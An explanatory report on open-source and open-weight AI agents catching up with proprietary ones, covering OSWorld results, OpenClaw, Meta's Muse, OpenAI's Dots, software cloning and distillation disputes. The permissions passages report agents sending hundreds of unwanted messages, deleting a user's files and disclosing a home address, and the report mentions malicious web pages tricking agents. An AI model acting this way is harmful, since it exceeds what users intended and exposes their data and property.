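A fully open copy needs an open-weight model that can operate a computer, but ordinary ones were very bad at it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which can read images, completed 5.0% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to train such models on examples of people using computers. The team came mainly from XLANG Lab and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models.

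The researchers first wrote a program that people could install on their own computers to record the screen, mouse and keyboard while they worked. The resulting dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, covering more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The average task takes 18.6 steps.

A raw recording can contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses. The researchers merged these into meaningful actions, such as one click or one typed sentence, and paired each action with a screenshot from just before it. For clicks, they used a screenshot from just before the mouse began to move. Otherwise the pointer would already be on the right button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

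These recordings show what a person did but not why. A model trained directly on about 27,000 of them completed only 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning for every step. Claude compared the screenshots before and after each action to judge whether the action was correct. It also wrote out what the person might have been thinking, including the plan, the memory of earlier steps and the expected result. If someone adding a table to a slide had clicked in the wrong place, the training skipped that click, but the reasoning for the next step could mention the mistake and explain how to correct it.

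A small Qwen model trained on about the same number of recordings reached 18.5% with the reasoning and other improvements, such as seeing its last three screenshots. Larger models and more data produced the remaining gains. The table shows percentage success rates on OSWorld-Verified with up to 100 steps.

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, before this training | open | 5.0 |
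| UI-TARS-72B | open | 27.1 |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | closed | 31.4 |
| OpenCUA-32B | open | 34.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | closed | 41.5 |
| OpenCUA-72B | open | 45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 61.4 |

UI-TARS, released in the same month as OpenAI's Operator, came within about four points of it. OpenCUA-32B overtook Operator, and the project's code became public on 13 August 2025, according to XLANG Lab. OpenCUA-72B followed in early October and beat Claude 4 Sonnet, though by only one point when compared with Claude's better score of 43.9%, achieved with 50 steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few days before OpenCUA-72B, was 16 points ahead of it.

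OpenCUA's models run without any proprietary service, so they meet the definition of a fully open copy when combined with the published harness. Their training was less independent. Besides the reasoning written by Claude, the 72B model was trained on 8,000 sessions in which OpenAI's o3 operated a computer. Moonshot AI supplied the computing power, up to 480 Nvidia A100 chips, and recorded the Ubuntu tasks. It released about 5,000 of these tasks, while the 32B model was trained on about 20,000, so an outsider could download the finished model but not repeat its training exactly.

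*CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines 12 tests for desktops, browsers and phones into one open platform with more than 30,000 tasks that a program can check. It includes harnesses for 14 families of models and a cheaper imitation of OSWorld's desktop, so a team with an open-weight model no longer has to build its own training environment.

### The lag up to late 2026

Since OpenCUA, open-weight models have usually matched leading proprietary scores on OSWorld-Verified within a few months. The figures below come from Yutori, Steel.dev and the OpenCUA results. They use each model's best score, and the only proprietary models included are from OpenAI and Anthropic.

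| Proprietary model | Open-weight model that matched it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, January 2025: 31.4% | OpenCUA-32B, August 2025: 34.8% | almost 7 months |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, May 2025: 43.9% | OpenCUA-72B, October 2025: 45.0% | just over 4 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025: 62.9% | Kimi K2.5, January 2026: 63.3% | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: 72.7% | Kimi K2.6, April 2026: 73.1% | 2½ months |

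The best open-weight score that Steel.dev had confirmed by October 2026 was 82.0%, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released on 22 September. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had passed that level on 28 May with 83.4%, so the lag was just under four months. The lag would be longer if measured from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model available only to selected users, which scored 85.4% in a retest. The best proprietary model in the official results, Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0% in August, four points more than MiMo.

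The result also depends on which models count as open. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld* (2026), a list of scores and prices, ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first with 86.1% and labels it open source. Steel.dev found that the weights Alibaba had published belong to a related text-only model, which can't read screenshots. The same list labels Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as open source, with 84.8% in August. If that label is correct, the lag behind Claude Fable 5, which scored 85.0% in Anthropic's own test in June, was only about two months. Holo3, a specialised model from H Company, scored 80.4% in April, higher than any OpenAI or Anthropic model working alone in the official results at the time. If H Company had already published the weights, there was briefly no lag on this test.

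But OSWorld no longer distinguishes well between the best models. If a tenth of the tasks are faulty, a model that scores 86% may be close to the highest score it can honestly get, and weaker models will catch up with it on the test even if they remain well behind in ordinary use. XLANG Lab has therefore made a harder version, which Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes. Most of its 108 tasks take a person over an hour, and agents need more than 250 steps on average.

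The gap is much wider on this test. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 44.3% of the tasks and Kimi K2.6 completed 4.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a fairer comparison, because Opus 5 is a newer model and used a tool for sending actions in batches. Sonnet scored 72.1% on the older test in the official results, one point less than Kimi, and neither model used batching on the new test. Sonnet fully completed ten of the long tasks (9.3%) and Kimi completed five. Those counts are small, but Sonnet also led by 33.9% to 22.1% when partly finished work counted.

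MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has since reached 26.9% with its M3.1 Flash model, close to the 27.3% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If MiniMax has published the model's weights, open agents have already closed much of the gap with proprietary ones on long tasks too.

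## What happened when the open-source agent came first?

The open-source product came first for always-on personal agents, unlike for Deep Research, Manus and Operator. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of the open-source agent OpenClaw on 24 November 2025. Meta and OpenAI launched comparable products, Muse and Dots, about ten months later, so if there was any copying, the companies copied OpenClaw.

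### One programmer's project

Steinberger had spent 13 years building a PDF software company. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, reports that the prototype of OpenClaw took one hour. Steinberger "was annoyed that it didn't exist" and had an AI model write the code. Like OpenManus's three hours, this hour covers only a first prototype. The version that became famous came after at least two more months of work.

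By January 2026 the project was called Clawdbot, a play on Claude, the Anthropic model that many users ran it on. Anthropic objected, and Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. That same week another developer opened Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to each other, and the publicity also drew attention to OpenClaw. OpenClaw had 145,000 GitHub stars by early February and 247,000 by 2 March, more than four times as many as OpenManus had in November 2026.

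OpenClaw is a harness that runs on the user's own computer and calls a model from another company, such as Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or DeepSeek. The user connects it to a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram and writes to it as if to a person. If someone on a train asks it to book a table for four on Friday, the message goes to the program on their computer at home, which adds what it has stored about them and sends everything to the model. The model works through the usual loop of tool calls, opening a browser to find and book a restaurant, and the answer arrives in the chat.

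According to VentureBeat (2026), OpenClaw combined features that earlier agents had offered separately: tools, a sandbox for running code, lasting memory, skills and links to messaging apps. OpenClaw stores its memory as plain text files on the user's disk. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular job, and users can install skills other people have written.

OpenClaw also keeps running between requests, so it can start work without a prompt. Steinberger told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the agent had worked out how to transcribe voice messages, though nobody had programmed it to, and had checked on Steinberger after surgery.

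### What the companies sold at the time

OpenAI already had an agent that could act on the web. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), a user could ask it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, using its own computer. But Isa Fulford, from the team behind it, explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the user had to start every task. The Decoder reported that the agent needed explicit confirmation before any high-impact action, sent emails only in a monitored session called Watch Mode, and blocked bank transfers by default.

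OpenClaw could start tasks on its own, reply in the chat app the user already had, and work with the files and logins on the user's machine. No company decided which of its actions needed approval.

Anthropic's products were closer to the open-source agent. Claude Code already worked directly on a user's computer, and in January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which does office tasks using a person's files and tools. Harrison Chase, the chief executive of LangChain, told VentureBeat that coding agents are effectively general-purpose agents, because they can write a program for whatever the task requires.

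OpenAI's Codex could also control a whole computer if its user allowed it. The Decoder reported that in January Altman told developers he had resolved not to give Codex full access but gave in after two hours. He feared that other people would do the same, because the agents were so convenient and failed so rarely, and that society would "sleepwalk" into a crisis. So OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling agents with much of OpenClaw's power to people willing to switch off the limits, but neither company had yet turned them into a personal assistant that was always running.

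### Were they holding back for safety?

Chase, who runs LangChain, said of OpenClaw that "OpenAI is never going to release anything like that," and added that it couldn't. On this view, OpenClaw succeeded because it was "unhinged", and a cautious company could not have made it. LangChain had forbidden its own employees to install OpenClaw on company laptops. But Chase was inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company.

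The companies' own statements support only the narrower claim that OpenAI restricted particular actions, such as bank transfers, because of the risks. Only commentators' inferences suggest that it had an always-on agent it could have released and chose to withhold. Fulford said agents should act unprompted "in future", which sounds more like an unfinished feature than a withheld one.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered a question about OpenClaw on 29 April in Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). He called it and similar agents a "very exciting glimpse" of what should be possible, but also "pretty rough". Users had to open a terminal and configure a long list of things to set up OpenClaw, and he guessed that hundreds of thousands of people, or a few million, could do that. Meta wanted a polished version that was easy enough for billions.

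Zuckerberg also said that few existing agents were good enough to give to "my mother". His explanation was about polish and ease of use, though that standard could include safety. Another reason to wait was that Meta had been building prototypes on its older models and on models rented from other companies until it released Muse Spark, its first strong model in some time.

Steinberger connected the delay to safety more directly. When he joined OpenAI in February, he set out to "build an agent that even my mum can use", and wrote that this would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely", according to Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. This helps explain why a company would need longer than one programmer would, but it isn't evidence that any company held back a finished agent.

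### Steinberger's move to OpenAI

Steinberger announced the move on 14 February 2026, less than three weeks after OpenClaw became widely known. Zuckerberg had also approached him. OpenClaw's servers were costing Steinberger up to $10,000 a month, and OpenAI could offer access to its newest models. On X, Altman called Steinberger a "genius" who would drive the next generation of personal agents, and predicted that this work would "quickly become core to our product offerings".

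OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, and the project passed to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support. VentureBeat called the deal an acquisition, but OpenClaw kept its MIT licence, so OpenAI's competitors could keep building on it.

OpenAI gained from OpenClaw's users too. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had made ChatGPT the default model service for OpenClaw, hoping that many OpenClaw users would buy subscriptions, while Anthropic treated the same users as a cost. An open-source agent can bring customers to the company whose model it runs on, which gives that company a reason to help the agent spread.

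### The responses of March 2026

Nvidia introduced NemoClaw in mid-March, about seven weeks after OpenClaw's rise. It is a set of free services meant to make OpenClaw more secure and reliable, so that large businesses will feel comfortable using it. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, so it profits from popular agents no matter who makes them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy.

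Several other companies also built on OpenClaw's code instead of replacing it. In China, Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing an OpenClaw-based program internally.

Anthropic built a rival feature, Dispatch, and released it in the same week as NemoClaw. It lets a person use a phone to start a Cowork task that runs on a computer elsewhere. One enthusiastic user estimated on X that it did 90% of what OpenClaw does "in a 90% more secure way", but these figures were praise, not measurements. Perplexity previewed Personal Computer, an agent that runs on a Mac and can use local files, and the data company Snowflake released an agent for office tasks.

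Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that excitement around OpenClaw led these companies to speed up their plans, and that the attention Cowork attracted in January brought more users to OpenClaw. Dispatch took only seven weeks, but it added remote control to an agent that Anthropic already had. A complete service for ordinary consumers took until September.

### Muse, Cue and Dots

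Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users talk to it through its own app or WhatsApp. It runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta hosts for each user, and keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can fill in forms, book travel and negotiate a lower bill. It can also make suggestions unprompted, such as a dinner party menu that takes the guests' diets into account. Most people can use it free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month.

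*个人AI大发布时代来了，我们真的需要Muse吗？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿), describes Cue, which Manus launched on 28 September. Each Cue agent has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. It can take a phone call, leave a summary, and pay for things within a budget that the user sets. Separate accounts expose less of the user's private information, because the agent doesn't always have to act through the user's own accounts. They also raise the question of who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

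OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September, less than a day after it delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and communicates through ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams or the phone. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* that the user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. OpenAI first offered dots to Pro and business customers, then opened them on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month.

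### How much each agent may do by default

Meta and OpenAI adopted the always-on design but limited it more than Steinberger had. The table lists the main limits, with OpenAI's July 2025 agent for comparison.

| Agent | Where it works | Main limits at the start |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | A computer of its own | Confirmation before high-impact actions, and no bank transfers |
| OpenClaw | The user's own machine | Few, with the sandbox off until the user turns it on |
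| Muse | Meta's cloud | Approval before sending an email or buying something |
| Cue | A computer of its own | A budget for payments |
| Dots | OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI's rules on when to ask, which the user can adjust |

OpenClaw's limits depend mostly on its user. Many early users gave it root access (complete control of the computer) on unsecured machines. Some regretted it after one agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages and another deleted files belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta employee.

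Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, that controls its access to the internet by allowing each action Muse proposes, blocking it or asking the user. Both run on the same virtual machine, but Meta separated them at the system level, so everything Muse sends out must go through Sentinel. Muse can also use passwords without seeing them, and it pays with card numbers that work only once. If a malicious web page tricked Muse, Muse's actions would still have to get past Sentinel, and it couldn't reveal those passwords.

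Users can give Muse permission for a single task, service or transaction, or for a fixed period. Meta's executives told Axios that they did not want Muse to request approval for every small action, because people would begin to approve requests by reflex (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Anthropic had found that this happened with Claude Code. Muse therefore requests approval for sensitive actions and goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

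A user can still authorise more than they intended. The technology blogger Matt Robb let Muse handle sales on Facebook Marketplace and chose "always allow". Muse sent Robb's home address to a buyer, who turned up at the door, according to a Guardian report cited by 爱范儿. Robb had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer. His choice gave Muse about as much freedom on Marketplace as an OpenClaw agent would have had, although Sentinel still controlled its access to everything else.

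OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve every purchase. If Cue can spend its budget without approval for each payment, a customer who dislikes OpenAI's check can already avoid it by switching to another company's product. The pressure on OpenAI's restriction would then come from a proprietary competitor as well as from open-source developers.

Privacy is the main reason a cautious person might prefer OpenClaw. Its memory stays on the user's disk, though the model provider receives whatever the harness puts in a prompt. Muse keeps the user's data on Meta's machines, and Meta can use conversations for training unless the user opts out. Meta said at launch that before the end of the year it would release a version encrypted with a key only the user holds.

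### Ten million accounts

Zuckerberg said on 21 October, six weeks after Muse came out, that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, according to the broadcaster CNA. The Next Web put OpenClaw's total at 3.2 million users, which fits Zuckerberg's guess in April about how many people could install it.

By these figures, Muse reached about three times as many people as OpenClaw, and reached them much faster. The comparison is rough, since a Muse account counts even if its owner tried the agent once and gave up, and OpenClaw's users may be anywhere in the world. OpenClaw's users are also hard to count because they run the program on their own machines. Still, the difference in reach is unsurprising, since more than 3.5 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps each day, and Muse is free to try and can be installed without a terminal.

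OpenClaw gave a few million mostly technical people an always-on agent months before Meta did. Meta then gave one to many more people, most of whom would probably never have installed OpenClaw. A company that delays such a feature can't keep it from enthusiasts, but it can greatly affect how many other people use it.

### The open alternatives in autumn 2026

Anyone who wanted an open-source version of Muse or Dots already had one. The OpenClaw Foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August, nine days before Muse came out. The new version installs faster, has a redesigned interface and lets several people share a session in the cloud. These changes narrowed the gap in convenience that Zuckerberg described in April, but OpenClaw 2.0 still left the sandbox off by default.

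NanoClaw, a smaller alternative, runs its agents in containers, which are sealed-off environments that limit what a program can reach on the computer. It suits organisations that want an agent like OpenClaw with narrower access. In autumn 2026, it gave them an option besides a careful company's product and a less cautious open-source project.

OpenClaw can also be fully open if it runs on an open-weight model, and some Chinese developers have adapted it to run on DeepSeek's. OpenClaw users still lack the services that come with Muse and Dots. Muse's customers, for example, get free cover for lost or damaged purchases through the payment company Stripe.

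### Who set the pace?

OpenClaw's success led some observers to conclude that open-source developers were now leading and companies were following. *OpenClaw's ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026) argues that an independent developer, not OpenAI or Anthropic, had come up with the next big thing. It adds that models might be becoming interchangeable. Steinberger's decision to join OpenAI counts against the second point, because access to the company's newest models would have been a poor reason to join if models were interchangeable.

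The events of February and March suggest that OpenClaw influenced the companies. OpenAI hired its creator and announced that personal agents would be central to its products. Nvidia built a service around the code, and Anthropic released a feature that users immediately compared to OpenClaw. 爱范儿 also sees OpenClaw's influence in Dots, which uses several models, connects to different messaging services and runs constantly in the background. The resemblance alone proves little, because any always-on assistant has to run in the background and give people a way to reach it.

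But the companies were planning agents like this before most people had heard of OpenClaw. In July 2025, four months before Steinberger published anything, Fulford said that agents should act without being asked. That remark is better evidence than Zuckerberg's statement that a personal agent had been the focus of Meta's AI lab "from day one", which he made after OpenClaw had become famous. Anthropic had Cowork on sale in January. In February, *OpenClaw Might Be a Security Nightmare for OpenAI* (Olson, 2026) described Anthropic and Google as already racing to build agents that act independently.

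Meta's timetable also suggests that OpenClaw had limited influence. The company spent about ten months developing Muse Spark and had released it by April 2026, so the work must have begun well before OpenClaw existed. Zuckerberg told investors that the product team could not build on a strong in-house model until that release. OpenClaw may have shaped the team's work between April and September, but it was probably not the reason Meta wanted a personal agent.

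By September, Muse was a more immediate competitor to OpenAI than OpenClaw was. It had reached the top of the download charts, and Fried describes Dots as a response to it. OpenAI and Muse's maker would probably have pushed each other towards always-on agents even if Steinberger had stayed in retirement.

OpenClaw most likely brought some launches forward, especially the smaller ones in March, and showed that people wanted such an agent enough to put up with a difficult installation. It is impossible to tell from the launch dates how many months earlier those launches came. OpenClaw had less effect on permissions. Meta and OpenAI spent most of 2026 competing with a free agent that had few limits, but both still launched products that ask the user before taking sensitive actions.

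## Which parts of an agent can be copied in days, and which take months?

Open-source developers can usually rebuild an agent's harness in days, but they need months to match its model and have rarely matched the hosted service around it. That is why the OpenManus group could finish a prototype in three hours, while a fully open rival to Operator took almost seven months.

### Why the harness is quick to copy

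The harness is ordinary software, and its central loop is short. Much of the rest already exists as free code, such as the browser tools that Hugging Face and OpenManus borrowed. A developer copying a new product mostly has to connect existing parts and write the model's instructions.

A launch demonstration shows developers what to connect, because anyone watching can see that the agent writes a task list, opens a browser and asks before it pays. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one AI company makes a breakthrough and others realise they can do it too and put their effort into repeating it. Epoch AI was discussing new kinds of models, but the effect should be stronger for harnesses, because a demonstration reveals much of a harness's design and almost nothing about how a company trained its model.

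Public tests such as GAIA and OSWorld help developers improve an initial copy without access to the original product. For example, a developer can change how the harness stores its history, rerun the test and keep the change if the score rises.

AI coding tools also write much of the code. A model wrote Steinberger's one-hour prototype of OpenClaw, and by autumn 2026 developers were using these tools to imitate much larger programs.

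### AI-written clones of commercial software

In October 2026 Brandon Thomas, a developer in Atlanta, released free open-source imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat, under the name ArtCraft. He built them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to TechSpot's *Software is over*. PHLEARN, a site that teaches photo editing, reports in *ArtCraft* (2026) that the Photoshop imitation took two weeks. Thomas soon added versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

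The clones were far from finished. Thomas first promised "100% parity within a month" and later said 99% would take months rather than years. Users reported that basic functions didn't work properly. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* concluded that they weren't ready to replace Photoshop or Premiere. Thomas's co-founder, Michael Caffrey, said the team was "shocked by how well they actually worked" (Futurism, quoted in Rao, 2026, *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation*).

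Thomas took two weeks to build a program that looks like Photoshop, but he estimates that he needs months to build one that could replace it. Professionals rely on many small features that never appear in a demonstration, and each takes work to find and reproduce.

A quick copy can also lack security. Cloudflare published a replacement for Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, that one engineer had written with AI in a week. Security researchers then found dozens of vulnerabilities in it, according to eordano's blog post *AI Clones and the Explosion of Libre Software* (2026). Similar flaws in an agent's harness could do more damage, because it may hold the user's passwords and run commands on their computer.

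Adobe's programs run on the customer's machine, where a copier can examine them, but agents such as Dots run on a company's servers. A project called OccupySaaS is trying to copy hosted software, starting with the login service Auth0 and the sales software Salesforce. Its developers can't examine the programs, so they work from the public documentation and from how each service responds to requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Disgruntled software developers start ambitious open-source revolt*. The project shows how developers might copy a hosted agent, but it was new in November 2026 and doesn't yet show how well the method works.

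A basic agent harness is a much smaller program than Photoshop. If an AI tool can help one developer, Thomas, produce a rough version of Photoshop in two weeks, it is unsurprising that a developer can build a rough harness in a day. But Thomas's tool was a proprietary model, so even a copy that runs without any company's help may have been quick to build because of a company's model.

### The leak of Claude Code's source

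On 30 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code easier to copy by releasing a version that included a source map, a file that turns the scrambled code customers receive back into the code programmers wrote. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the file and published more than 512,000 lines of recovered code, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The code also exposed two possible future features, Kairos and autoDream. Anthropic confirmed the leak to Fortune (2026) and blamed human error in packaging the release.

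Anthropic withdrew the package, but GitHub users had already made more than 40,000 copies. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports 8,100 takedown requests. Meanwhile, developers began rewriting the program so they could share it without Anthropic's code. IBTimes UK's *More Open Than OpenAI* reports that Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used an AI tool to convert it to Python. eordano writes that the cloning happened overnight.

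IBTimes UK calls these "clean-room" rewrites. In a traditional clean room, one group studies the original program and describes what it does, and a second group that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. A conversion that starts from leaked code doesn't obviously qualify. The case also started a wider debate about copyright and AI-generated code.

The rewrite is weaker evidence about copying speed than ArtCraft, because Jin could work from the original's design. It also changed less than the number of takedown requests suggests. OpenAI had already published Codex's harness, so developers had a good example to learn from. Anthropic had leaked Claude's harness but not its weights, so anyone who ran a rewrite still needed a model. Only Anthropic and its competitors sold the best ones.

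### Why a model takes longer

Using a product doesn't reveal its model's weights, so anyone copying it has to train another model. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood every new method on the day of a rival's launch would need a training run of perhaps three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

The follower usually doesn't understand every method and has to experiment. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), two Chinese developers of open-weight models, use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the two companies combined.

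Published research shortens the search for a working method. Epoch AI gives the example of a small group of academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative.

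To train a model for agents, a developer also needs tasks, a safe place to attempt them and a way to check the results. Other models can now supply many of the tasks, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did for the QUEST research agents. In reinforcement learning, the model might try 16 times to find the cheapest refundable flight on a simulated travel site and succeed three times. Training then makes the choices in those three attempts more likely. If they involved more searching than the others, the model learns to search more, the habit Qwen3-32B lacked.

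Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the attempts also have to come from the model being trained. A follower can therefore borrow a rival's published methods, and even use the rival's model to write tasks, but must still pay to generate the attempts with its own model.

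### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher). In the original sense, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough for that, so today the student usually learns from the teacher's finished answers. For an agent, the developer might have the teacher carry out thousands of tasks, record every tool call and the reasoning behind it, and train the student to imitate the records. OpenCUA and QUEST both did a version of this openly.

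Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs, a technique called distillation. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3% and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.3%. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, they scored 71.5% and 62.1%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA. A small model can thus learn a narrow skill well while picking up much less of the larger model's wider knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not by the factor of ten that would make up for its smaller resources.

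In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it alleges the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

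Anthropic alleges that the companies targeted the skills that agents need. It lists tool use and coding as MiniMax's targets, and says Moonshot's aims included developing agents that operate computers. Some prompts were allegedly used to collect answers for training, and others to generate tasks for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

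Lambert replied that the effect varied greatly between the companies. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. For the other two, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion, most of them MiniMax's. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, had 20 billion. But researchers have seen that more data from a stronger model sometimes makes the student model worse. Lambert thought Anthropic's concern was fair but did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' progress.

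Interconnected, a newsletter by Kevin Xu, similarly predicts that some companies would suffer a temporary setback if distillation became impossible. Small independent companies would be hit hardest, while large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Anthropic considers distillation more important, arguing that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models.

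Others disputed which kinds of distillation count as ordinary practice. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, notes that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. But LawAI thinks some Chinese developers have gone well beyond ordinary practice. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States wants to shape access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, to suit its own interests.

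Anthropic's counts come from its own records, which outsiders can't check. It also has an interest, because it competes with the three companies and supports limits on chip sales to China. Lambert has an interest too, because he trains open models partly on other models' outputs. Both agree that distillation helps somewhat, but neither estimates how many months it saves. If it saves many, proprietary companies can partly control how far behind open models are. Epoch AI notes that these companies could reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave followers with weaker models to distill.

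### Measuring the lag

In 2026, several groups estimated how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones. Epoch AI and Mozilla each fitted a single average. Hugging Face gave a range, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated a lag for each major release.

| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
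| Epoch AI | Combined scores from many tests, averaged since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | How long a task models can complete half the time | 4.4 months |
| Hugging Face | When models reached similar places on a general leaderboard | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka | Combined scores on the day an open model came out | roughly 2 to 6 months |

Raschka, who writes about how language models work, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight release, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

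The lag between open and proprietary models depends on when it is measured. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag was still counted from 1 September and had grown to 93 days.

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model is released, and then it drops. If a new leading open model came out every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would climb from 64 to 154 days before each drop and average 109 days. An announcement that an open model is "only two months behind" can therefore be correct even if users of open models are, on average, about three and a half months behind.

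Epoch AI's figure is an average of this kind. On its index, open models have typically trailed closed ones by 8 points since January 2026, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are less precise than the result suggests. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, with a range of 150.8 to 161.4. Both ranges are wider than the 8-point average gap, so the lag for any one pair of models could be quite different from the estimate.

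Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. It times how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that was about 12 hours. The length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, according to Mozilla's fit, and a model that is 4.4 months behind is therefore behind by a factor of

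2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open model can complete tasks of about seven hours at the same rate. Mozilla also found that this task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile because it extends a simplified fit well beyond the data.

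### Is the lag shrinking?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open developers have taken about half as long to catch up with proprietary ones in each new period of language model history. It divides that history into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and tests each period's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Each period began when a proprietary developer moved well ahead, and open developers then worked out what had changed and caught up.

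Testing each period separately makes sense, because models from 2023 could barely begin the tasks that now distinguish good agents, and today's models get nearly full marks on the tests from 2023. But three periods are very few for inferring a trend, and the result depends on where each one begins. Raschka's figures don't fall steadily. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, was 71 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released more than two years later, was 64 days behind, and the models between them were further behind.

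Lambert expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable kinds of work possible. In the same Interconnects essay, Lambert names coding as the one field where open models should stay close. Developers can train on the vast amount of public code, and a program can check whether new code works.

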